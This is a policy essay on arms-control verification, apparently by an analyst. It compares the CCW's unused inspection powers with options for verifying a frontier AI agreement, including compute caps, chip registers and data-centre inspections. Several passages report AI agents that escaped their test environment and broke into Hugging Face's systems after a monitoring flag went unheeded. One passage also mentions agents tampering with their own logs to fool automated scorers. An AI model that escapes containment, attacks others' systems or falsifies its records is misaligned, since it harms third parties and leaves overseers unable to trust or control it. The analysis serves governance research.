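The International Fact-Finding Commission, which the European Union had proposed as a model for the CCW, was established in 1991. Fewer than eighty countries recognise its authority in advance, and Russia withdrew its recognition in 2019. Without that recognition, the commission needs the consent of the governments involved. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, wanted the commission to investigate. The commission offered its services to the American and Afghan governments, but neither accepted.

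The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission's only known investigation followed an explosion in April 2017 that hit a vehicle carrying monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in separatist-held eastern Ukraine, killing an American paramedic. The OSCE asked the commission to organise a forensic inquiry, so no government had to accuse another to start one. The investigators found that the vehicle had hit a recently laid anti-vehicle mine that was probably not meant for the monitors, and that laying such mines on a road civilians used broke the laws of war.

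This is close to what a CCW inquiry would have done, since Amended Protocol II covers anti-vehicle mines. The experts reported within five months and established what had happened, but their mandate did not include identifying who had laid the mine. The monitors kept to paved roads, and nobody is known to have faced trial.

Switzerland and the Red Cross then tried to create a regular meeting on the laws of war. When their consultations began in 2012, the possible functions included fact-finding, but the list shrank as governments objected. By 2015 the proposal was for voluntary meetings with national reports and discussions of general themes, which would not examine particular conflicts. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent still failed to agree on it that December. Governments continued the talks until 2019 without success, with Russia among the leading sceptics.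 The proposal was even milder than the CCW's 2006 decision, so that decision might not win consensus today.

### Whether an unused power deters

The table compares what each procedure found with what governments did next.

| Procedure | Use | Finding | What states did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa Convention, Article 8 mission | None known | None | Informal talks with accused governments |
| Chemical weapons, challenge inspection | None | None | Questions to Russia in 2021, without inspection |
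| Chemical weapons, investigations in Syria | Repeated since 2014 | Government forces used sarin and chlorine | Suspended Syria's voting rights, 2021 to 2026 |
| Biological weapons, Security Council complaint | Russia's complaint, 2022 | None | Council rejected an investigation |
| International Fact-Finding Commission | One inquiry, 2017 | Recently laid anti-vehicle mine on a civilian road | Safer routes for monitors |

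Governments faced serious allegations over Syria's hidden stockpile, Navalny's poisoning and the mines in Izium, and in each case they did not use the strongest procedure available. A power to investigate may go unused because it deters every violation, but that does not explain these three cases.

The earlier inequality gives a rough idea of how credible a threat of inspection has to be. In the example with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 25%. Suppose that intelligence agencies alone have a 5% chance of finding a breach, and that a challenge inspection would find it 80% of the time. If u is the chance that somebody demands an inspection, then

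p = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.8u) = 0.05 + 0.76u

For p to reach 25%, u, the chance of a demand, must be about 26%. If a government thinks that chance is 2%, p is only 6.5%, so the breach is still worthwhile. After almost thirty years without a challenge inspection, 2% seems closer to what a government would expect than 26%.

A power to investigate may still have some effect in private even if it is never used. A small country that is asked discreetly about a suspicious factory has more reason to answer properly if an inspection could follow, and outsiders would never learn of the exchange. Russia's reply in 2021 suggests that the threat of inspection matters much less to a powerful country with allies and military secrets.

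The CCW proposals of 1980 to 2005 mostly resembled the procedures that states have left unused. They relied on a government to complain or to report its own failure, and on experts who would assemble only when there was a case. A CCW committee of that kind would probably have had few cases, and might not have had one about the petal mines in Izium. The investigations in Syria relied on permanent staff, who could start work without one government accusing another, and on majority votes instead of the CCW's consensus.

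A similar CCW body could have examined the mines on both sides of the front in Ukraine. It would have had access to territory Ukraine holds, and relied on fragments, videos and witnesses elsewhere. It could have said which mines were the version without a self-destruct mechanism, a question neither government has answered in its papers. More countries might then have signed a joint condemnation, though nothing in the Syrian record suggests either army would have stopped using the mines.

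## Two views on a frontier AI agreement without inspection

Governments have rarely used the investigative powers in their treaties, and the CCW's parties never agreed to create any. States could copy the CCW and begin an agreement on frontier AI with promises, reports and consultation. Some researchers, officials and company leaders favour starting this way, usually as a step towards something stricter. Others argue that an AI agreement without verification would collapse, or would leave the states that kept it worse off than if they had signed nothing.

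### The case for starting without inspection

States can usually reach an agreement sooner if it doesn't require them to admit inspectors. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on warning one another about nuclear accidents that could spread radioactive material across borders. It has no inspection provisions and entered into force the following month. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has detailed inspection rules, took more than a decade to negotiate.

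Waiting for verification could take a long time with AI too. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the necessary technologies. If governments insisted on verification first, companies would go on training more capable models in the meantime without any agreement.

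Inspection also carries risks for the state that admits it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) focus on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer a deal in which both build less. Each needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other is complying. But the same information can show an enemy where to strike, so a state may lose more security by allowing inspection than it gains from the deal.

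The argument comes down to a comparison of two quantities. Let a be the least openness that would assure a rival of a state's compliance, and s the most openness that the state can allow without endangering itself. A deal is possible only if

a ≤ s

Coe and Vaynman find that this condition failed in three cases: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers for much of the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq shows how the danger can arise. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Weeks before those reports, American and British aircraft had bombed some of these services.

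For frontier AI, *a* may be high and *s* low. A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. An inspector who could examine the computers closely enough to tell what they were training might also learn where the company keeps its weights and how it protects them. A rival could use that knowledge to steal in a few days a model that took the company months and a great deal of money to produce. The army that feared showing ten foreigners its minefield had less to lose, because they could not take the minefield with them.

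Coe and Vaynman's theory, however, only partly supports the case for starting without inspection. It explains why states refuse inspectors, but it also implies that they will usually reject an agreement altogether when they cannot check one another. The CCW is a partial exception because it mostly restricts how armies use weapons and leaves them free to arm. A limit on training AI models would restrict arming if governments saw the models as a source of military power.

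States have sometimes avoided the need for inspection by limiting only what they could monitor from outside. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a year a complete ban on nuclear tests would require. So they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect for itself, and both went on testing underground for nearly three decades. Their 1972 agreement on strategic missiles limited launchers, which satellites could count, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

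An AI agreement could take the same approach, because large data centres are hard to hide. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images and building permits, and intelligence services can presumably do better. They also watch the trade in advanced chips. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers can already deter one another without a treaty. A state that sees a rival approaching dominance in AI could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

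Surveillance from outside can show that a building exists and roughly how much power it draws, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Deterrence by sabotage therefore depends on guesses about how the chips are being used, and a wrong guess could lead to an attack on a permitted project. Governments that took this danger seriously might come to want inspectors for their own protection.

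Another argument is that an agreement without inspection can build habits of cooperation, and checks can come later. The best historical example began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states promised to give notice of large military manoeuvres but gave no one the right to inspect them. In Stockholm in 1986, the same states lowered the threshold for giving notice and agreed to inspections on their territory that they could not refuse. A 1990 treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe included much more thorough inspections.

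Some researchers propose similar first steps for the United States and China. In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries. They found shared concerns about the reliability and transparency of AI systems and recommended talks on them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, examines which joint research would give away the least and concludes that verification methods might be a suitable topic. Under this approach, rivals could begin by designing the checks together, before either side had to accept them.

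The European example depended on an unusual change in Soviet policy, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and dropped the objection to inspectors. By contrast, the CCW's parties have adopted no stronger compliance rules in the twenty years since the 2006 decision left them free to do so, and the Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectors for more than fifty years.

### The case for verification from the start

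Advocates of verification start from how much a party might gain by breaking an agreement. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said companies could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement with them. He was confident that he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could settle the matter between themselves if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China. Amodei's company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but governments share his worry about enforcement.

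Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, have drafted a treaty to stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes verification a key part of the deal because the parties would not trust one another. The treaty would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and the parties would enforce the cap by tracking chips and checking how owners use them.

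A government that expected a decisive military advantage from AI might see the gain from breaking the agreement as larger than any penalty, so even certain detection would not deter it. But inspection can also reduce that gain if it exposes the breach while rivals still have time to catch up.

Suppose two countries agree to a pause, one secretly breaks it, and a model's ability on some measure doubles every four months of work. If the secret lasts a year, the violator ends up eight times ahead. If inspectors discover the project after two months and the other country resumes work at once, the violator's lead is about 1.4 times and may never be decisive. A satellite photograph that reveals a new building after a year would be much less useful than a warning in the second month.

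Early warning matters to honest governments as well as to potential cheats. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence resembles a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both held back, because the race itself is so dangerous, and races only for fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would rather cheat even if the other cooperates.

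A small example, with invented numbers, shows what verification does for a government in that position. It values mutual restraint at 10 and racing at 4, whatever its rival does. If it holds back while the rival secretly pulls ahead, it loses 20. Let q be the chance that the rival keeps its word. Holding back is the better choice if

10q − 20(1 − q) > 4

which requires q to be above 80%. Few governments would be that sure of a rival. If inspection exposed cheating early enough to reduce the loss from 20 to 2, the condition would be

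10q − 2(1 − q) > 4

and q would only have to exceed 50%. Inspection would help here even if nobody ever punished a breach, and even if it did not change the rival's intentions at all.

Katzke and Futerman's premise may be wrong. A government that doubted the dangers of superintelligence, or expected to control it, would value winning the race above mutual restraint. It would refuse inspectors or try to deceive them, and a treaty that relied on trust would fail even sooner.

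Ben Harack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments' ability to agree at all may depend on being able to check compliance. On their account, dropping verification to get a quick deal might lose the deal, because cautious ministries would refuse to sign. The CCW avoided this problem by asking its members to give up little that they valued. An AI agreement without inspection could do the same, but it would then leave the most dangerous work unrestricted.

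Advocates of verification can also point to promises that competition has weakened. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for its own models, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies heavily on published roadmaps and risk reports, which partly replace the earlier limit on development.

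This is fair evidence that a burdensome promise weakens when rivals have not made the same one and the company cannot tell what they are doing. It is weaker evidence about agreements, because Anthropic had made its promise alone and changed the policy openly, much as the Baltic states left the mine ban by giving notice. An inspector would have had no breach to report. Competitors had made no matching commitment, and verification would have become useful only once they had.

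An unverified agreement could also do harm by giving people false reassurance. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a ban that other countries were keeping. An AI agreement of this kind would bind open societies more tightly than closed ones, since journalists and employees would probably expose a breach by an American company sooner than one by a secret military laboratory. American officials therefore have another reason to want checks, although they may also be the most anxious to keep foreign inspectors out.

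How much verification an agreement needs depends largely on what the states promise. A promise to warn others about a dangerous accident needs little, because a government that hides the accident avoids only a few days' embarrassment and may need its neighbours' help. The case for verification is much stronger for a cap on training, which would require governments to give up something they may badly want. Advocates of starting without inspection have a strong case as long as they start with accident warnings and don't present them as a substitute for the cap.

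### Three arrangements from September 2026

The governments and companies involved have so far made the lighter kind of promise. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They planned to hold the next exchange no later than November.

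Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be only stylistic, or the two sides may not have agreed on which systems they are discussing. The announcement gave neither government a right to check what the other reports.

An incident channel resembles the convention on nuclear accidents more than the CCW. The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident only after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation, and an AI system that attacked foreign computers would likewise leave traces on them. A channel could help the two governments tell an accident from a deliberate attack, which is important between nuclear powers. It would reveal little about a model that misbehaved inside a laboratory and never got out. The CCW's record also suggests that governments may not report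 reliably, since fewer than half of its parties submit the yearly compliance report.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. According to *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, 2026), Trump described the accord as morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

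An external auditor would be an outsider with access, which the CCW does not provide. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over the result, as a state would have had over an expert it invited from the CCW's pool. Banks and listed companies also choose and pay their auditors, but regulators can punish those auditors and investors can sue them. The AI companies' accord provides for neither, so its value will depend on whether the auditors publish their findings.

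The pledges on embedded evaluators come closest to inspection. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

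Someone who works inside a company for months can learn far more than an auditor who reads its documents. Embedded evaluators could see whether a company tests its models before using them internally and notice when staff cut corners. But the company could end the arrangement or keep them away from a sensitive project. The pledges also give foreign governments no assurance. China would have little reason to trust a report on OpenAI by American evaluators, and the United States has no comparable promise from Chinese companies. If the evaluators do their work without leaking weights or secrets, they will at least weaken the argument that inspection has to expose such information.

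### The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW's parties have their own AI problem, autonomous weapons, but it is separate from frontier AI. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A frontier model running in a data centre does not pick targets and attack them, and a rule on autonomous weapons would not restrict the training of frontier models. The two subjects overlap when an army builds a frontier model into a targeting system, and even then the rule would apply to the weapon.

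The talks are still informative, because many of the governments that would have to accept an AI agreement have spent years discussing software in a forum without inspectors. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met for thirty days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 it adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future instrument. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) called this a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical division. Austria said that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute.

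The elements mostly apply the existing laws of war, and the compliance provisions grew thinner as the text approached adoption. Readers can compare the December 2025 draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) with the chair's September explanations.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Chair's changes or explanations, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | What counts is what the system is capable of, whatever its designers intended |
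| Making, storing and transferring | States "shall refrain" if the weapon cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph removed |
| Violations | States must prevent and suppress them | Wording adjusted to reflect states' differing obligations |
| Incidents | States must have internal mechanisms to investigate and report | Apparently cut back, to avoid interfering in "internal matters" |

The definition avoids the weakness in Protocol III that lets an army call a burning shell a smoke round. According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, said the group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. An outsider can at least test what a captured weapon can do, but would need its makers' files to learn what they intended.

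The deleted paragraph on manufacturing was the only rule on possession, so it was the one peacetime inspectors could most easily have used. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Brazil expected later negotiations to return to the subject.

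The December draft does not let anyone outside a state check what that state does. It encourages states to share their experience of legal reviews, in which a government's own lawyers decide whether a new weapon is lawful, but sharing is voluntary and makes allowance for national security and commercial secrets. The chair's summary when he presented the final elements, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covered the definition, the laws of war, human control, risk reduction and accountability. He did not mention reports to other states, consultation or verification.

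Those who wanted a stronger text did not make verification a main demand either. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Both would make breaches easier to recognise, because a machine that attacked a person would have broken the rule whatever the circumstances, but neither would give anyone the job of looking for breaches.

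Türkiye came closest to discussing inspection when it sought to rule it out. On the last day, its delegate asked the group to record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". She also said that the elements created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Later that month, Russia similarly argued that each state should decide on the specific forms and methods of human control.

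These positions matter more for autonomous weapons than they would for mines. A deminer can read a label and a doctor can recognise a burn, but wreckage from a drone may not show whether a person approved the strike. Anews likewise notes that public information about reported attacks does not always establish how far humans were involved. An investigator would need the software, the mission settings and the operator's records, all of which the accused army holds. The CCW has survived without inspectors partly because breaches of its rules are visible, but breaches of a protocol on autonomous weapons would be much harder to see.

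The November 2026 Review Conference gave an expert group a two-year mandate, which was less than many states had wanted. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaign groups had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement quoted by Anews.

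The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that the experts will draft a text first and the parties will decide at the end whether it is binding, non-binding or a mixture of both, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can only regulate. Neither he nor the UN's disarmament chief said anything about how states would check compliance.

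If the parties adopt the text as a protocol, the 2006 decision will probably cover it. States would then have to consult one another and report yearly on autonomous weapons, using the existing form. A non-binding text might not require even that. Governments that do not know whether a text will bind them also have little reason to discuss how others would check their compliance, so any proposal for doing so is likely to come late in the two years, leaving little time to agree on it.

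## Where frontier AI differs from mines, incendiaries and lasers

A limit on training AI models would be even harder to check from outside than a limit on autonomous weapons, which at least leave wreckage. The usual proposal is a compute cap, a ban on training any model with more than a set number of calculations. Miotti (2023) drafted an early version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Whether a cap could work without inspectors depends on what outsiders can see, how much there is to gain from a secret breach, how fast others must respond and who has to obey.

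### What outsiders can see

When incendiary weapons burn a town, thousands of people see it, but a training run happens inside a building that looks the same whether or not the model exceeds the cap. The chips keep no trace of the run afterwards, and the trained model is a file that fits on a few hard drives.

Outsiders learn more if the developer releases the model, because they can test it and estimate how much computing went into it. But a government that broke the cap for military reasons would keep the model to itself. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them false results.

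A breach of a cap on training compute is easier to judge than a breach of the weapons rules, because it depends on whether a training run exceeded the limit, not on what a commander expected. But it is difficult to find out how much compute a run used, because the developer keeps the logs.

A break-in in July 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn from an attack's effects alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets. The company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it could not tell which model was behind it.

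The agents were OpenAI's, and had broken out of their test environment while the company was testing an internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking problems. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert came two days later, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June. Staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation.

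The incident gives some support to people who would start without inspection, because an attack on somebody else's computers became public within days. But the victim could see only the damage. Identifying the culprit required OpenAI's records and its willingness to publish what it found, and a government running a secret military project would have had strong reason to keep quiet. A breach of a compute cap might also have no victim to notice it.

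A company's records may be wrong even if the company is honest. Some AI agents have tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions so that an automated scorer would accept their answers. A government that relied on a company's logs could unknowingly sign a false declaration.

### What a secret breach is worth

A secret breach is worthwhile for a government when the gain, G, exceeds p × C, where p is the chance of detection and C is the loss from being caught. The table applies this inequality to invented numbers, all in the same unit. C is higher for AI than for lasers because other governments would presumably care more about a breach. The last two columns show the chance of detection at which cheating stops being worthwhile.

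| Secret breach | G | C | Break-even p if the violator keeps the gain | Break-even p if exposure wipes out the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers for one army | 1 | 10 | 10% | 9% |
| A useful but temporary AI lead | 20 | 60 | 33% | 25% |
| A decisive AI lead | 100 | 60 | None | 63% |

A 20% chance of exposure would deter an army from using lasers, and journalists and doctors might create that much risk without any inspectors. The same chance is too low to deter a project seeking a temporary AI lead. If the lead would be decisive, even certain detection fails to deter when it comes too late to take the gain away. Inspectors could deter such a project by finding it early enough to wipe out the gain, but they would need to succeed about five times in eight.

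The main question is therefore whether governments believe that a lead in AI can be decisive. Rivals have tended to catch up, which is some evidence that it cannot. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also argue that once AI systems can do AI research, those systems might produce far more capable ones within months or a few years, which could turn a short lead into a long one. Nobody has observed this, so a government would have to guess its G. A government that saw only a 5% chance of a decisive lead, and no other benefit, would put G at 5, and a detection chance of about 8% would be enough to deter it.

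The danger of the technology also reduces G. Scher and colleagues say that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction. Suppose a government believes that its secret project has a 90% chance of a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost it L. The project is worth starting only if

0.9 × 100 > 0.1 × L

so a government that put the disaster at more than 900 would keep the cap even if nobody was watching. An agreement without inspection would suit governments that all thought this way. The trouble is that each would have to know that the others did.

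### How quickly others must respond

Under the CCW's 2006 mechanism, governments report on 2026 by 31 March 2027. Even an honest government could therefore take 15 months to report a breach that began on 1 January 2026.

AI systems can change a great deal in that time. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If time horizons double every four months, they rise about 13-fold in 15 months, and almost 50-fold by the November meeting where the parties would first discuss the report.

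METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, in which models must succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, gives roughly four months. Over 15 months, the slowest rate produces a 5-fold rise and the fastest a 34-fold rise. METR's correction in March lowered the scores of recent models by up to a fifth, so the fastest rate is probably somewhat too high.

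METR also warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the best models had already reached that limit. A 13-fold rise from 16 hours would be about 215 hours, or more than five working weeks, and no current test can confirm such a rise.

The length of a task is also a poor measure of power over other countries. The figures describe progress across the industry, so a violator would gain the whole difference only if its rivals had stopped. But the contrast with the CCW's weapons holds even at the slowest rate. A minefield discovered 15 months late may have killed people in the meantime, but the mines have not improved. A penalty that arrives after four years, as Syria's did, would be useless against a rival's training run.

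Consultation can move faster than the reports, because a government may ask a question at any time. An AI agreement could also set a deadline for the answer, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days, without admitting inspectors.

### Who has to obey

The CCW's rules bind governments, which apply them mainly to their own armed forces. Private companies train most frontier models, so a government that joined a similar agreement on AI would have to make those companies comply. It would need a law, an agency to enforce it and a way to find out what the companies were doing.

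There are precedents for this. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit civilian factories, and the mines protocol obliges states to suppress violations by anyone on their territory. The small number of companies is also an advantage. Morrow's study of wartime conduct found that rules were easier to keep when a high command controlled the weapon, and a few companies with enormous data centres are more like an army's few lasers than like mines that any platoon can lay. The advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper and more companies can afford it.

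Blame is harder to assign for an AI breach than for a breach by an army. A company from one country may rent chips from a provider in another, and the decision to breach the rules may be its own or a government's. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to help with this. A host government should usually notice a breach before foreigners do, so reporting it promptly shows good faith and staying silent looks complicit. This is sensible up to a point, but OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done, and its government could hardly have known sooner. A silent government might simply not know about the breach, and a missing report is already weak evidence of anything under the CCW.

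AI companies worry that inspectors will leak secrets to competitors, some of them in the same city, as well as to the enemies that armies worry about. An inspection team would have to keep secrets from both.

### The 2006 mechanism applied to a compute cap

Suppose a group of states promise that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and they adopt the CCW's 2006 decision unchanged to support the promise. State A then suspects that a company in state B has exceeded the cap tenfold.

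Under paragraph 1, A asks B for consultations. This might work better than it does after an air raid, because B's government may not know what the company is doing, and the request could lead it to examine the company's records and stop the project. But if the government ordered the training run, it can reply that the chips were serving customers, and A has no physical evidence like a bomb casing to show otherwise. Any other procedure, such as a visit by neutral experts, has to be voluntary.

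A can also raise the matter at the parties' next meeting under paragraphs 2 to 4, but B can block a finding there, as an accused government can in the CCW. Disputes over observers would be particularly harmful, because researchers and former employees of the company would be the people most likely to know something.

The yearly report in paragraph 5 suits a compute cap better than incendiary weapons, because a cap is a technical standard and Protocol III contains none. Under the heading on technical requirements, a government could list every training run above a tenth of the limit, with the number of chips, the location and the total compute used. Some governments would already have such figures. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But a government could still choose which headings to fill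 in, and other governments could not tell from the report whether its totals were true.

Paragraph 7, on national laws, would matter most, since companies obey domestic law and not treaties. But it requires a state only to take appropriate steps, "including legislation, as appropriate", so a government that decided no legislation was appropriate would leave its companies free to ignore the cap.

Paragraph 8 as written would not help, because it covers only wilful harm to civilians in war, and a training run injures nobody. The drafters would need new offences, such as knowingly exceeding the cap or filing a false declaration. Prosecutors could probably prove a false declaration more easily, because they would only have to compare the declared figure with the actual one.

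Paragraph 9 of the decision covers instructions, operating procedures and training, which for frontier AI would apply to company staff instead of soldiers. The staff who let the OpenAI evaluation continue on 27 June had to decide on the spot. A written procedure for when to stop a run and whom to call might have changed their decision.

The pool of experts, in paragraphs 10 to 15, would help governments that want to comply but do not know how to count the computing used in training. It's not obvious whether the total should include further training of an existing model, or the computing that produced its training data. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for further training, at a tenth of their main one. An expert could advise B on such questions, but A could not send one to B.

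OpenAI's response to the July attack resembled a request to this pool. It asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. They still published 91 pages, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work that included the models' written reasoning. METR called this an excellent precedent. The inquiry shows how much outsiders can find when a company opens its records, though OpenAI had admitted responsibility before they started.

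Finally, paragraph 18 applied the 2006 decision to all parties at once, which was possible because the decision required few new laws. A cap on private companies would require new laws nearly everywhere, so a conference decision would bind nobody in practice until each parliament had passed them. On the whole, the mechanism could help a government deal with a defiant company, but it gives other states almost nothing to use against a government that broke the cap.

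### Counting chips and visiting data centres

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to determine whether a developer did the work it declared, whether that work obeys the rules, whether any known data centre has done undeclared work, and whether any undeclared data centres exist. A violator will choose the easiest route, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, p is about 20%.

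A chip register would record each chip's location from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could stop production if tracking failed.

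Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. Epoch AI looked only at the largest sites, and governments could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

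American export controls may provide a trial of verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspections of foreign data centres as relatively established and proposes a newer method, which requires buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. A buyer that had secretly moved 500 of its 10,000 chips would have about a 5% chance of being able to return all 59 chips in a random request (0.95 to the power of 59). The method would be intrusive, and China would probably regard it as a tool of American trade policy. It would also show only that the buyer still has the chips, not what they have computed.

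That requires someone to enter the data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as "currently deployable", with the strongest precedents of any method. They take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. This matters more here than at a chemical plant, because chemicals leave traces in a building for a long time, while chips can finish a forbidden run on Monday and be serving customers on Tuesday. The most demanding form of audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to detect deception, is not yet feasible. Until better instruments exist, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors permanent access to the chips. Their proposal would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent outside a monitored site.

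### Instruments, secure chips and informants

Instruments could monitor data centres between visits. A meter can record how much power a data centre uses, and an analyst can use that to estimate how much computing its chips did. If the developer declared much less, its declarations are incomplete. Separate trusted computers could also repeat parts of a declared run to check the result. Baker and colleagues consider the sensors easy to add to existing chips, but the analysis poses unsolved technical problems.

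The error in such estimates could also hide a breach. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and the estimate is accurate to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go undetected. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 5,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about two months.

Network devices could record the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. These devices have yet to be built and tested for this purpose, and the most secure versions would need new hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, which would be simpler. This would supply raw evidence for later checks without requiring rivals to trust the same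 processor. It would miss anything that never crosses that connection, and the proposal is too new to rely on.

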